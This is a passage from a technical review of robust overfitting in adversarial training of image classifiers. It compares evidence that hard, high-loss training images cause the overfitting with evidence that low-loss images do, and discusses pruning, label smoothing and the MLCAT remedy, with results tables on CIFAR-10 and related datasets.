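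This dependence on budget resembles the one in real networks but has a different cause. In the formula, g does not depend on ε, because adversarial training of this linear classifier ends at the same boundary as ordinary training. The gap widens only because the attack at test time is stronger. The result therefore can't explain why a stronger attack during training makes the later epochs more harmful. It also describes only the end of training, not a peak followed by a fall.

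### The nonlinear theory

The second result concerns the Lipschitz constant of a neural network, which is the fastest rate at which the network's output can change as its input changes. A small perturbation can change the output only slightly if the constant is small, but may flip the prediction if it is large.

The labels are +1 and −1, the network's output lies between them, and the loss is the squared error. The result depends on the quantity

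$$\gamma = \sigma^2 + h^2 - C$$

Here σ² is the variance of the label given the image, which measures how ambiguous a group of images is. If the less likely label turns up for 15% of similar images, σ² is about 0.5, and if it turns up for 2.5%, σ² is about 0.1. The spread h is the distance by which an attack can move the output in either direction on every training image, and C is the average adversarial training loss. When γ is positive and the network has far more weights than there are training images or pixel values, the Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, at least roughly

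$$\frac{\gamma}{128}\sqrt{\frac{nm}{b\,c\,\log(4WJ/\gamma)}}$$

where n is the number of training images, m the number of pixel values in each, and b the number of weights. The constant c describes how the data spread out, W limits the range of the weights, and J limits how fast the output changes with them.

The proof has four main steps:

1. Even the best possible predictor has an average squared error of σ², because part of the label is unpredictable.
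2. The attack adds at least h² to the squared error on each training image. If the loss under attack is C, the loss on the unaltered images is therefore at most C − h².
3. This makes γ the minimum amount by which the network's error on its unaltered training images lies below σ². The network can get below σ² only by matching the unpredictable part of the labels, which means memorising them.
4. For data of the kind that Liu and colleagues assume, a smooth function of many input values takes nearly the same value on most images in a group. To match thousands of unpredictable labels, the function has to be steep, and a larger γ requires a steeper one.

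If h² = 0.05 and C = 0.10, γ is 0.45 for an ambiguous group with σ² = 0.5 and 0.05 for a clearer group with σ² = 0.1. The lower limit on the Lipschitz constant is then at least nine times as high for the ambiguous group.

For a full training set, Liu and colleagues compute a limit for each group and take the highest. The following example illustrates this over a run, again with h² = 0.05.

| Images | σ² | C early | γ early | C late | γ late |
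|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 0.90 | −0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Early in training, only the easy group has a positive γ, so it sets the limit. Late in training, the hard group sets a much higher limit. This matches the order in which networks fit the two groups. It also gives the high-loss account a mechanism, because fitting ambiguous images late in training forces the network to become steep.

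But γ also rises as training loss falls, for images of any difficulty. In the table, fitting the easy images more closely raises their γ from 0.05 to 0.09. The theorem therefore implies that closely fitting ambiguous images is the main danger, but it doesn't rule out harm from closely fitting easy ones. Since C can't be lower than h², γ can't exceed σ², so the theorem guarantees nothing for images whose labels are completely predictable.

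Its prediction about the perturbation budget ε is less clear. At a fixed training loss, a larger ε raises h and therefore the limit. In practice, a larger ε also makes the training loss harder to reduce, which lowers the limit.

The limit is also far too low to explain the behaviour of real networks. For ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 pixel values each, the formula gives about 0.006 when γ = 0.45 and both c and the logarithm are set to 1. The output of a network with a constant that small would hardly change with the input, so every useful classifier easily exceeds the limit.

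Nobody can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a network this large, so Liu and colleagues estimated upper limits. After training at 8/255, the estimate was about 145,000 for the easiest 10,000 images, 936,000 for random ones and 5.7 million for the hardest. In a run on the full training set, the estimate was near the value for easy images early on and near the value for hard images at the end, as the theory suggests. Although these are upper limits and not the constants themselves, a 39-fold difference between easy and hard images is difficult to dismiss. But the estimate also rose throughout the run on the easiest images, where robust test accuracy did not fall. A rising Lipschitz constant, at least as estimated here, is therefore not enough to cause robust overfitting.

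### Removing hard images from the training set

Removal experiments avoid the main weakness of the run on the hardest images, because the network still learns robustness from the remaining images. Chengyu Dong and colleagues removed increasingly large shares of the training set, either at random or starting with the lowest-quality images, and trained a network from scratch each time. They used PreAct ResNet-18 with PGD training and with TRADES, and tested with AutoAttack.

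On CIFAR-10, removing low-quality images eliminated robust overfitting once about 30% of the training set was gone under PGD training, or about 50% under TRADES. The more low-quality images remained, the more robust accuracy dropped. Removing the same number of images at random usually left robust overfitting prominent, so the smaller training set can't explain the improvement. Labelling mistakes alone can't explain it either, because 30% of the training set is 15,000 images, far more than are likely to be mislabelled.

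This experiment is the best evidence in this group that hard images are necessary for the fall in robust accuracy, because it compares the best epoch with the last and controls for the size of the training set. It lacks a control run without the easiest 15,000 images. If robust overfitting also disappeared in that run, difficulty would not be the explanation.

Peak robust accuracy changed much less than the drop did. By removing the lowest-quality examples first, Chengyu Dong and colleagues could discard up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and lose less than one point of peak robust accuracy with PGD training. The next table shows peak accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after they removed the lowest-quality 20%. All the tests used a budget of 8/255.

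| Method | Training ε | Robust, all images (%) | Robust, 20% removed (%) | Clean, all images (%) | Clean, 20% removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 48.12 | 48.24 | 83.92 | 82.26 |
| PGD | 12/255 | 48.95 | 49.22 | 76.08 | 77.85 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 48.18 | 49.35 | 81.73 | 78.16 |
| TRADES | 12/255 | 45.40 | 46.85 | 76.56 | 73.53 |

The gains in robust accuracy from removing these images are between 0.1 and 1.5 points, and clean accuracy usually falls. The gains shrink as networks get larger, and removal lowered robust accuracy for a large Wide ResNet trained at 12/255. Chengyu Dong and colleagues therefore present removal as a way to study the problem and advise against using it as a defence.

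*The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) presents selection more favorably and proposes building small training sets for robust networks from easy images, meaning those whose loss during training is least sensitive to changes in the input. Images that are hard by this measure often lie near sharply curved parts of the decision boundary, where attacks succeed more easily.

### How hard images could damage a network

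Chengyu Dong and colleagues also suggest how the damage happens. An attack on an ambiguous photograph of a ship may add what amount to real features of an airplane. Training then forces the network to label those features "ship", and it gradually stops using them to recognise airplanes.

To test this, they took an adversarially trained network at its best epoch and trained it for 30 more epochs with attacks aimed mainly at one class. Robust test accuracy on airplanes was markedly lower when the attacks pushed images towards "airplane" than when they pushed them towards other classes, while accuracy on the remaining classes was about the same. The same happened with automobiles and ships. When the extra training used only high-quality images, the differences were insignificant.

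This explanation fills a gap in the label-noise argument by predicting which test images the network will start to misclassify. It is still a conjecture about normal training, where the attacker doesn't aim at a single class. The test shows that hard images can cause this kind of forgetting, but not that the forgetting accounts for most of the usual fall in robust test accuracy.

### Pruning 10,000 easy or hard images

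Lee and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and removed either the easiest or the hardest 10,000 images.

| Images removed | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Easiest 10,000 | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| Hardest 10,000 | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Removing the hardest images from the training set raises robust accuracy by 1.56 points, while removing the easiest fifth lowers it by 2.09. If low-loss images were the harmful ones, removing the easiest fifth should raise accuracy. Lee and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls because hard images make up a larger share of the remaining images.

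The robust figures appear to come from adaptive auto attack, a strong test similar to AutoAttack, since the same baseline scores 51.80% under adaptive auto attack elsewhere in the paper. Lee and colleagues do not say in the main text whether the figures are from the best epoch or the last. They are probably close to the peak, because the baseline's accuracy under PGD is 56.44%, near the peak that Rice and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 and well above their final figure. If so, the comparison shows how the two groups of images affect peak robust accuracy but gives little evidence about the decline after it.

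When Lee and colleagues pruned hard images, the gain in robust accuracy grew until they had removed about 20% of the training set and then shrank. Removing the hardest 10% raised robust accuracy by 0.76 points at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and by 0.68 points at 4/255, but lowered it by 0.34 points at 2/255. This fits the view that a larger budget makes more images harmful.

Pruning looks more useful in the results of Lee and colleagues than in those of Chengyu Dong and colleagues, who found no benefit for a large Wide ResNet. The studies used different networks and budgets, but the timing of the pruning may matter more. Chengyu Dong and colleagues left the images out from the start, whereas Lee and colleagues trained on the full set for the first 90 to 100 epochs before pruning. The networks trained by Lee and colleagues could therefore learn from hard images early and avoid memorising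 them late. This explanation would agree with the runs in which Liu and colleagues added harder images step by step and found that the added images helped only when training stopped early.

### Why the test attack matters

The choice of attack at test time can reverse the apparent effect of removing hard images. When Chengyu Dong and colleagues removed the lowest-quality 20% of CIFAR-10, peak accuracy fell by about 2 points under PGD but stayed about the same or rose slightly under AutoAttack. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10%, accuracy fell from 56.44% to 56.18% under PGD but rose from 51.80% to 52.56% under adaptive auto attack.

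Chengyu Dong and colleagues' explanation is that hard images lie close to the decision boundary, so the permitted perturbations of images from different classes can overlap. Training on them may then distort the loss surface and make it hard for PGD to find the worst perturbation, so the network would look more robust under PGD than it is. Any comparison of easy and hard images that relies on PGD alone is therefore biased in favour of the hard ones, by an amount as large as many of the effects being measured.

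### A model of memorisation

Lee and colleagues add a theoretical argument for why hard images should lower robust accuracy. In their two-class model, a normal image has one robust feature, which an attack can't reverse, and many non-robust features, which it can. A hard image has a memorisation feature in place of the robust one. This feature works reliably on the training set but can be reversed on new images.

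Adversarial training gives no weight to the non-robust features and divides the weight between the robust feature and the memorisation feature in proportion to the numbers of normal and hard images. The robust feature gets four times the weight of the memorisation feature with 40,000 normal images and 10,000 hard ones, and they get equal weight with 25,000 of each. Lee and colleagues prove that robust accuracy falls on both normal and hard test images as the number of hard training images grows.

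The model assumes much of its conclusion, because it defines hard images as containing nothing robust to learn. The proof also requires the classifier to have a nonzero constant offset. Normal test images have no memorisation feature, so the classifier scores them by the robust feature plus this offset. If the offset is zero, shrinking the weight on the robust feature doesn't change the sign of the score, and accuracy on normal images stays the same however many hard images the training set contains. The run on the hardest 10,000 images supports the assumption about hard images more strongly than the theorem supports the conclusion.

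### Changing how the network trains on each group

Some methods keep every image instead of pruning, but treat easy and hard ones differently. Liu and colleagues argue that successful remedies for robust overfitting work because they keep the network from fitting hard images. One of their examples is instance-adaptive training, which gives each image its own perturbation budget. The budget grows by 1.9/255 if the network classifies the image correctly under a slightly larger attack, and shrinks by the same amount if the network fails at the current budget. Hard images end up with small budgets, and robust test accuracy falls much less than in plain PGD training.

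This supports the high-loss account less than it seems to. The same rule also gives easy images larger perturbation budgets, and the stronger attack keeps their loss from approaching zero. The method should therefore also work if low-loss examples cause robust overfitting.

Lee and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with label smoothing, lowering the label of the true class from 1 to 0.9 for either only the hardest images or only the easiest. Smoothing the hard images' labels raised robust accuracy about as much as pruning those images did, with a smaller drop in clean accuracy. Smoothing the easy images' labels lowered robust accuracy.

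They then made the amount of smoothing depend on difficulty. If s is an image's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, the true class gets a label of

$$1 - (1-\lambda)\,s$$

and the other classes share the rest equally. With λ = 0.6, for example, the easiest image keeps a label of 1, an image in the middle of the scale gets 0.8, and the hardest gets 0.6. Lee and colleagues measured difficulty up to epoch 90 and applied the new labels from then on. For comparison, they gave every image the same label, with the same average amount of smoothing. The table shows robust accuracy under adaptive auto attack at 8/255, in per cent, including on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes.

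| Dataset | Plain PGD training | Hardest 10% removed | Uniform smoothing | Smoothing by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.80 | 52.56 | 51.99 | 54.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.36 | 28.05 | 27.67 | 29.33 |
| SVHN | 35.20 | 40.87 | 38.44 | 42.01 |
| STL-10 | 33.12 | 33.15 | 32.05 | 34.75 |

On CIFAR-10, uniform label smoothing adds 0.19 points, while smoothing by difficulty adds 2.23. The total amount of smoothing is the same in both cases, so the gain depends largely on which labels are softened. This favours the high-loss account.

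But these figures, like the pruning results, probably describe peak robust accuracy. In Yinpeng Dong and colleagues' tests, uniform smoothing cut the best-to-last drop by almost 3 points, much more than the 0.19 points here. A method can therefore reduce the drop substantially while barely raising the peak, so a fair test of the cause would have to report both for each way of distributing the smoothing.

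None of these groups set out to test the claim that low-loss examples cause robust overfitting. Liu and colleagues do not cite the 2022 paper by Yu, Han and colleagues that makes this claim, although the final version of Liu's paper appeared more than two years later. The ICML slides by Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), under the same title, do not mention it either. Lee and colleagues cite it only as a method for preventing overfitting, and do not discuss why an approach aimed at low-loss data should work if hard images cause the overfitting.

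## The claim that low-loss examples are the cause

Chaojian Yu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2022, after removing training images according to their current loss instead of their difficulty. They claim that when the training attack is strong, some images with a small adversarial loss cause robust overfitting.

### Losses under weak and strong attacks

They started with their CIFAR-10 runs at budgets from 0 to 10/255, in which robust overfitting appeared only at the larger budgets. They sorted the training images in each run by adversarial loss. Most images had a low loss at small budgets, but at larger budgets the losses were more spread out, with a considerable share of images at each end. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with a Wide ResNet, and under ℓ2 attacks.

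Some of this is unsurprising, since a weaker attack raises the loss less. But Yu and colleagues drew two questions from it:

1. The runs without overfitting contain few high-loss images. Would overfitting at 8/255 disappear if training left out the high-loss images?
2. A strong attack ought to produce high losses, so perhaps the low-loss images are the ones that don't belong. Would overfitting disappear if training left those out?

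We can't answer either question from the loss distributions, but they do narrow the claim. At small budgets the network trains almost entirely on low-loss images and shows no robust overfitting, so low-loss images can cause it only when the budget is large.

### Removing images by their current loss

To answer the first question, Yu and colleagues trained at 8/255 and removed high-loss images from about epoch 100, just before robust overfitting normally begins. They waited to keep the optimisation stable, because every image starts with a loss near 2.3, the value for guessing, and removing high-loss images from the start could leave the network with almost nothing to learn from. Robust test accuracy still fell markedly in these runs.

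To answer the second question, they removed low-loss images from the beginning of training, and robust test accuracy no longer fell. Both results held on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with a Wide ResNet, and under ℓ2 attacks.

Yu and colleagues tried several loss ranges for each kind of removal. In their published code, the name of the script for removing low-loss images suggests a range of 0 to 1.5. A loss of 1.5 means the network gives the true class a probability of e^(−1.5), or about 0.22.

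The set of removed images could change during training. Yu and colleagues describe removal as a special case of a training algorithm that checks losses again in every mini-batch, the small group of images processed for one weight update. An image with a loss of 1.4 has no influence on that update, but if its loss is 1.6 when it next comes up, the network trains on it again. Chengyu Dong and colleagues, by contrast, ranked the images once and left the same ones out for the whole run.

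### Images that became low-loss late

Some of the images with a low loss after epoch 100 already had a low loss before the learning rate dropped, while the others had a higher loss then. Yu and colleagues removed each group separately and found that the images whose loss had fallen after the drop caused most of the robust overfitting. However, their remedy treats all low-loss images alike.

That is a pity, because this may be the most informative result in the paper. A newly low image still had a loss above the threshold after about a hundred epochs of training, so it was relatively hard for the network. Suppose its loss averages 2.0 over the first 100 epochs and 0.5 over the last 100, for an average of 1.25 over the whole run. An image that was already low might average 0.8 and then 0.1, for an overall average of 0.45. Both count as low-loss at the end of training, but the newly low one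 is much harder on the scale that Liu and colleagues use.

Some of the images that newly count as low-loss will have been only just above the threshold at epoch 100, so not all of them are among the hardest. But the timing matches Lee and colleagues' finding that robust training accuracy on the 10,000 hardest images began to climb when the learning rate dropped. Many of those 10,000 images were probably moving into the low-loss range then.

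When training leaves out only the images whose loss has newly become low, the network can still push the loss on the originally low-loss images towards zero. If most of the overfitting disappears anyway, fitting those original images very closely must be fairly harmless. The split therefore supports the narrower claim that robust overfitting comes mostly from images the network fits late, rather than from low-loss examples in general.

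### Attacks that have become too weak

Yu and colleagues attribute the harm to the attack weakening during training. The budget stays at 8/255, but it raises the loss less as the network becomes more robust. An attack might leave an image with a loss of 2.0 at epoch 90 and only 0.3 at epoch 150. They argue that training on such weakly attacked images leads to robust overfitting once the loss has dropped to a certain level.

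If the network already resists the attack on an image, it isn't obvious why more training on that image would lower accuracy on other images. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) suggests a possible reason: a low-loss adversarial example has few adversarial features, so training on it is much like training on a clean image with random noise. The paper studies fast adversarial training, which uses an attack that takes less computation and can end in catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness to stronger attacks. When the researchers gradually discarded low-loss examples, the collapse did not occur, and both clean and robust accuracy improved.

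This reasoning may not carry over to PGD training. A low loss after a single gradient step can mean that the attack missed a harmful perturbation, but after ten steps it more often means that the network is robust on that example. The same researchers also found that leaving out examples with very high loss made training more stable, because the network otherwise over-memorised them, so their results don't show that only low-loss examples are harmful.

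The split between originally low and newly low images is a more serious problem for the explanation. The attack should generally have the least effect on images that have been low-loss since before epoch 100. If weak attacks caused robust overfitting, these images should do the most harm, but the newly low images do more. The change from a strong attack to a weak one might matter instead, but that is a different hypothesis and would need its own test.

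Yu's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Exploring Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, still attributes robust overfitting to some of the low-loss data and says that attacks that are too weak contribute to it. The thesis also proposes setting attack strength by a target loss instead of a fixed budget.

### Minimum loss constrained adversarial training

Leaving images out shrinks the training set, and adversarial training needs a lot of data. Yu and colleagues therefore designed a remedy that keeps the low-loss images but raises their loss. They call it minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT). For each mini-batch it works as follows:

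1. Attack every image and compute its adversarial loss ℓ_i.
2. If ℓ_i is at least a chosen minimum ℓ_min, leave it as it is.
3. If ℓ_i is below ℓ_min, replace it with an adjusted loss.
4. Add up all the losses, divide by the number of images in the batch, and update the weights.

This is standard adversarial training if the adjusted loss equals the original loss, and the experiment that removed low-loss images if the adjusted loss is always zero.

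The simpler form of MLCAT is loss scaling, which multiplies each low loss by whatever factor brings it up to the minimum:

$$\ell_i^{S} = \frac{\ell_{\min}}{\ell_i}\cdot \ell_i = \ell_{\min}$$

The optimizer must treat the factor as a constant when it computes the gradient, since otherwise the adjusted loss would be a fixed number with zero gradient. Scaling the loss then scales the gradient by the same factor. With ℓ_min = 1.5, an image with a loss of 0.3 contributes a gradient five times as large as usual.

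This is an odd way to stop a network from fitting an image, because the larger gradient still pushes the network towards the correct label. Yu and colleagues compare it to learning the low-loss images with a larger learning rate, which they say prevents the network from fitting them. Presumably the steps are too large for the network to converge.

The other form perturbs the network's weights w. It first finds the direction v in which a change of weights would most increase the total loss on the batch's low-loss images:

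$$v = \nabla_w \sum_i \mathbb{1}(\ell_i \le \ell_{\min})\,\ell_i$$

The indicator 𝟙 is 1 for low-loss images and 0 for the rest. The method then rescales v to a set fraction γ of the size of the weights and computes each low loss with the perturbed network:

$$v \leftarrow \gamma\,\frac{\|w\|}{\|v\|}\,v, \qquad \ell_i^{S} = \ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),\,y_i\big)$$

Here x′ is the attacked image. To lower this loss, the network has to classify the image well even when its weights shift in an unfavourable direction. The perturbation raises the low losses as a group, so it doesn't guarantee that each one reaches ℓ_min.

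### What counts as a low loss

Yu and colleagues set ℓ_min to 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and to 4.0 for CIFAR-100. The table translates these thresholds into probabilities.

| Dataset | ℓ_min | True-class probability at the threshold | Probability under a uniform guess | Loss under a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.0 | 0.018 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

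These are generous definitions of "low". On CIFAR-10, an image counts as low-loss even if the network misclassifies it, giving its true class a probability of 0.25 and another class 0.40. On CIFAR-100, a true-class probability of 0.02 is enough.

Low-loss images in this sense make up much of the training set, rather than a small, unusual group. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, tracked the losses in standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Late in training, more than 40% of the images (over 20,000) had a loss below 0.5, which means a true-class probability above 0.61. The share below 1.5 must be larger.

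Raising the threshold on CIFAR-10 from 0 towards 3.0 made the best-to-last drop smaller. Robust accuracy also improved at first, but above 1.5 it declined, and training sometimes collapsed. Yu and colleagues therefore chose 1.5 as a compromise between a small drop and high accuracy. They say the threshold should depend on the budget and the task but give no formula, so we can't tell from the theory in advance which losses are too low.

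### How well the remedy works

The next table gives results for PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It includes adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), an earlier method that perturbs the weights to raise the loss on all images instead of only the low-loss ones.

| Method | Best, PGD-20 (%) | Final, PGD-20 (%) | Drop (points) | Best, AutoAttack (%) | Final, AutoAttack (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
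| Plain PGD training | 52.29 | 44.43 | 7.86 | 47.99 | 42.08 | 5.91 |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90 | 56.87 | 0.03 | 28.12 | 26.93 | 1.19 |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48 | 57.65 | 0.83 | 50.70 | 50.32 | 0.38 |
| AWP | 55.54 | 54.64 | 0.90 | 49.94 | 49.69 | 0.25 |

Weight perturbation nearly eliminates the drop, and final accuracy under AutoAttack is more than 8 points higher than in plain training. Final accuracy on unaltered images is about the same (84.77% against 84.72%). The AutoAttack drop also shrinks on CIFAR-100, from 5.20 to 0.38 points, but on SVHN it shrinks only from 4.73 to 2.14 points.

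Loss scaling does not produce a robust network, although it seems even better at preventing the drop under PGD-20. At the end of training, more than half of the images that the network classifies correctly under PGD-20 are misclassified under AutoAttack. The gap was even larger for a Wide ResNet on SVHN, which scored 77.38% under PGD-20 and 34.21% under AutoAttack.

The scaled gradients may be the reason. Normally, the gradient of an image's loss with respect to the score of its true class has size 1 minus the probability of that class, so it shrinks as the network becomes confident. At a probability of 0.99, it is 0.01. Loss scaling multiplies this by 1.5/0.01, or about 150, so the gradient stays near 1.5, which is larger than the unscaled gradient for a badly misclassified image. The scores can then keep growing, and very large scores can keep PGD from finding adversarial examples. Yu and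 colleagues knew that scaling losses makes a network vulnerable to attacks that rescale the scores, but thought it didn't matter because they had designed this version only to verify the cause of overfitting.

A network with a best AutoAttack accuracy of 28% never had much robustness to lose, so its flat PGD-20 curve is weak evidence about what causes robust overfitting, as is the chance-level curve from Liu and colleagues' hardest images. On CIFAR-100, loss scaling had a lower best accuracy than plain training even under PGD-20 (20.09% compared with 28.01%).

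This leaves weight perturbation, where the comparison with AWP fits the low-loss account poorly. AWP has no loss threshold, and high-loss images usually contribute most to its perturbation because their gradients are larger. Yet its drop is about as small as MLCAT's, and its final AutoAttack accuracy is only 0.63 points lower. AWP also raises the loss on low-loss images, so this result doesn't refute the account. But targeting low-loss images seems to add little, and perturbing the weights may reduce overfitting for reasons unrelated to which images have a low loss.

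Hameed and Buesser called the existing explanations of robust overfitting conflicting and retested the weight-perturbation form with ResNet-18. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack dropped by an average of 0.47 points, compared with 5.40 for plain training, so the main result holds outside the original group. But the clean accuracy result does not, since clean accuracy ended at 81.78%, compared with 84.37% for plain training.

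They also found that about 20% of the training images still had a loss below 0.5 at the end of the MLCAT run, so the network was training on roughly 10,000 images with a loss far below the supposed minimum, and robust accuracy hardly fell. But the network's average true-class probability on the training data was only about 0.4, so it was much less confident overall than a network from standard training.

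Yinpeng Dong and colleagues proposed temporal ensembling as a remedy for hard images. Adding it to MLCAT raised final AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.5 points over MLCAT alone. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues had also reported success with temporal ensembling on SVHN, but it did not prevent overfitting there when Hameed and Buesser used it alone. They attribute this to the network fitting SVHN with high confidence very early, before the temporal ensembling penalty starts.

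### Differences between the two removal experiments

The removal experiments are better evidence about the cause than the remedy is, but they differ in more than which images they removed. One experiment removed high-loss images only from about epoch 100, while the other removed low-loss images from the start, so removing low-loss images changed the first half of training as well as the second.

The difference in timing probably did not produce the result. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting from the Feature Generalization Perspective*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023) removed images with a loss below 1.7 only from epoch 100 onwards, and robust accuracy still fell much less than it did without the removal.

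Yu and colleagues also report no control run that leaves out the same number of images from each batch at random. Such a run would probably still overfit, as Chengyu Dong and colleagues' runs on random subsets usually did. If training skipped a random 40% of images each time, it would still use every image about 60 times in 100 epochs, which is plenty for memorisation. The control would still be useful because removing images also changes the size of the weight updates. The algorithm divides by the original number of images, so if it removes 60 images out of 100, it averages 40 losses and 60 zeros.

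Another gap is that the AutoAttack results cover the finished remedies but not the removal runs. Loss scaling shows how misleading PGD results can be when training treats low-loss images in an unusual way, so it would help to know whether the network trained without low-loss images keeps its robustness under AutoAttack.

The run without high-loss images is harder for the high-loss account to explain. If memorising hard images after the learning rate drops causes robust overfitting, leaving out high-loss images from that point should reduce it. But a rule based on current loss doesn't necessarily keep hard images out. Suppose the cutoff is 2.0 and a hard image has a loss of 2.2 at epoch 100. If learning from other images lowers this to 1.9, the image returns to training and the network can memorise its label.

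The amount of data removed also matters. A cutoff that excludes only the most extreme losses could remove far fewer images than the roughly 30% that Chengyu Dong and colleagues had to remove to eliminate robust overfitting.

### How much low-loss images affect the weights

One reason to doubt that images with a very low loss do much direct damage is that they barely affect the weights. Suppose 90 images in a batch of 100 have a true-class probability of 0.99 and the other 10 have a probability of 0.2. Their losses are 0.01 and 1.61. The gradient of the loss with respect to the true-class score has a size of 0.01 for each low-loss image and 0.8 for each high-loss image. These sizes add up to 0.9 for the 90 low-loss images and 8.0 for the 10 high-loss images.

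This is only a rough guide, because an image's effect on the weights also depends on how strongly its scores respond to them, and many small pushes in the same direction can add up over a hundred epochs. But with a threshold of 1.5, most of the influence lost by removing the low-loss images must come from those in the upper part of the range. An image with a loss of 1.2 has a true-class probability of 0.30 and pushes with a strength of 0.70, about 70 times as much as an image with a loss of 0.01. The network is still fitting images with losses near 1.2.

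### Removal as a loss floor

The most important objection is that the experiment both removes low-loss images from the training set and limits how low the loss of every image can go, including the hardest. The losses are checked again in every batch, and an image stops influencing the weights as soon as its loss falls below 1.5, so training on that image cannot push its loss much lower.

Suppose a hard image has a loss of 2.5 at epoch 99. In ordinary training, its loss might fall to 1.4 soon after the learning rate drops and reach 0.1 by the end, when the network has memorised the label and gives the true class a probability of 0.90. When training leaves out low-loss images, the image's loss also falls to 1.4, but the image is then excluded. If updates from other images raise its loss to 1.6, training uses the image again until its loss falls back. Its loss ends near 1.5, which corresponds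 to a probability of about 0.22 for the true class, and the network never memorises the label.

The floor may even limit the fitting of hard images more than easy ones. The network can improve on easy images by training on similar ones, but in Lee and colleagues' memorisation test, training on other images did not help it with the hardest 5,000. If a hard image's own label stops contributing at a loss of 1.5, little else will lower its loss further.

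So anyone who blames the memorisation of hard images should also expect robust overfitting to disappear in this experiment. They should expect the same in the run without the newly low-loss images, because removing those images stops the network from fitting ones it had not learned by epoch 100. Neither result is a reason to prefer the low-loss account.

One of Yu and colleagues' own tests suggests that the floor matters more than the low-loss images' share of the training signal. They reversed loss scaling, dividing by the factor instead of multiplying by it, so that low-loss images counted for less than usual. The table shows how each treatment changes the gradient of an image with a loss of 0.3 when the threshold is 1.5.

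| Treatment of low-loss images | Factor on the gradient | Fall in robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0 | Disappears |
| Scaled down | 0.2 | Remains |
| Unchanged | 1 | Remains |
| Scaled up | 5 | Disappears under PGD-20, but the network is not robust |

Cutting the influence of low-loss images to a fifth did not remove the fall, and robust accuracy got worse. If training on these images were harmful in itself, the cut should have reduced the harm. Scaling down their influence slows the network's progress on them but still lets their loss approach zero, whereas leaving them out stops the network from pushing their loss below 1.5.

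## Where the two accounts contradict each other

Yu and colleagues report that small-loss data cause robust overfitting. They present this as the opposite of the finding by Yinpeng Dong and colleagues, who they say blamed large-loss data. That description is slightly inaccurate, because Yinpeng Dong and colleagues blamed the memorisation of hard images' labels, and once a network has memorised a label, the loss on that image is no longer large. Whether the two groups disagree depends on which images each means, and at what point in training.

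### The claims as predictions

Both accounts predict what would happen in a standard run if the network did not learn from certain images. Let Δ₀ be the normal best-to-last drop, and let Δ(A) be the drop when the network does not learn from the images in A. The high-loss account claims

$$\Delta(H) \approx 0, \qquad \Delta(E) \approx \Delta_0$$

where H is a fixed set of the images with the highest average loss over the run, and E is an equally large set of those with the lowest. The low-loss account claims

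$$\Delta(L_t) \approx 0, \qquad \Delta(\bar{L}_t) \approx \Delta_0$$

where L_t contains the images whose loss is below a threshold at training step t, and L̄_t contains all the others.

The second half of each claim matters as much as the first, because it means the result depends on which images are left out, not just how many.

H and L̄_t can differ a great deal, but if they contained the same images, the two claims would contradict each other outright. On one account, leaving out the high-loss images would stop the fall and leaving out the low-loss images would not. On the other, the reverse would be true.

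### What "high loss" can mean

The papers measure loss at different times. Liu and colleagues average it over all epochs of a run, while Yu and colleagues use the loss at the current step. For their label smoothing by difficulty, Lee and colleagues count mistakes only up to epoch 90, and on unaltered images instead of perturbed ones. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues computed each image's loss once, using a trained network. If that network comes from the end of training, the images with the highest loss are the ones whose labels it has failed to memorise, so the measure suits their argument badly.

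Grouping images by average loss gives a fixed set, whereas the set given by a threshold on current loss changes with every update. Most images are on both sides of the threshold at some point in training, because their loss starts near 2.3 and finishes below 1.5.

A network trains on an image whenever the image contributes to a weight update, but fits it only if its loss on that image falls. Some images contribute to updates for 200 epochs without the network ever fitting them.

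To see how much these distinctions matter, suppose three images each have one constant loss until the learning rate drops at epoch 100, and another constant loss afterwards.

| Image | Loss before the drop | Loss after the drop | Average loss | True-class probability after the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Hard, then fitted | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.67 |
| Hard, never fitted | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0.07 |

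The image that the network fits late counts as high-loss if we classify it by difficulty, but as low-loss if we classify it by its current loss in the second half of training. The next table shows how three removal rules treat each image.

| Rule | Easy | Hard, then fitted | Hard, never fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the hardest images by average loss | Trains as usual | Left out | Left out |
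| Leave out current losses above 2.0 from epoch 100 | Trains as usual | Left out unless its loss drifts below 2.0 | Left out |
| Leave out current losses below 1.5 | Left out | Trains until its loss reaches 1.5 | Trains as usual |

In both accounts, images that the model fits late in training cause robust overfitting. The explanation is that they are hard in the high-loss account and that their loss is low after epoch 100 in the low-loss account, so the accounts differ only in how they label these images.

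The two accounts contradict each other about the easy image. Pushing its loss from 1.2 to 0.1 is harmless on the high-loss account but harmful on the strict low-loss account. There are far more easy images like this one than hard ones.

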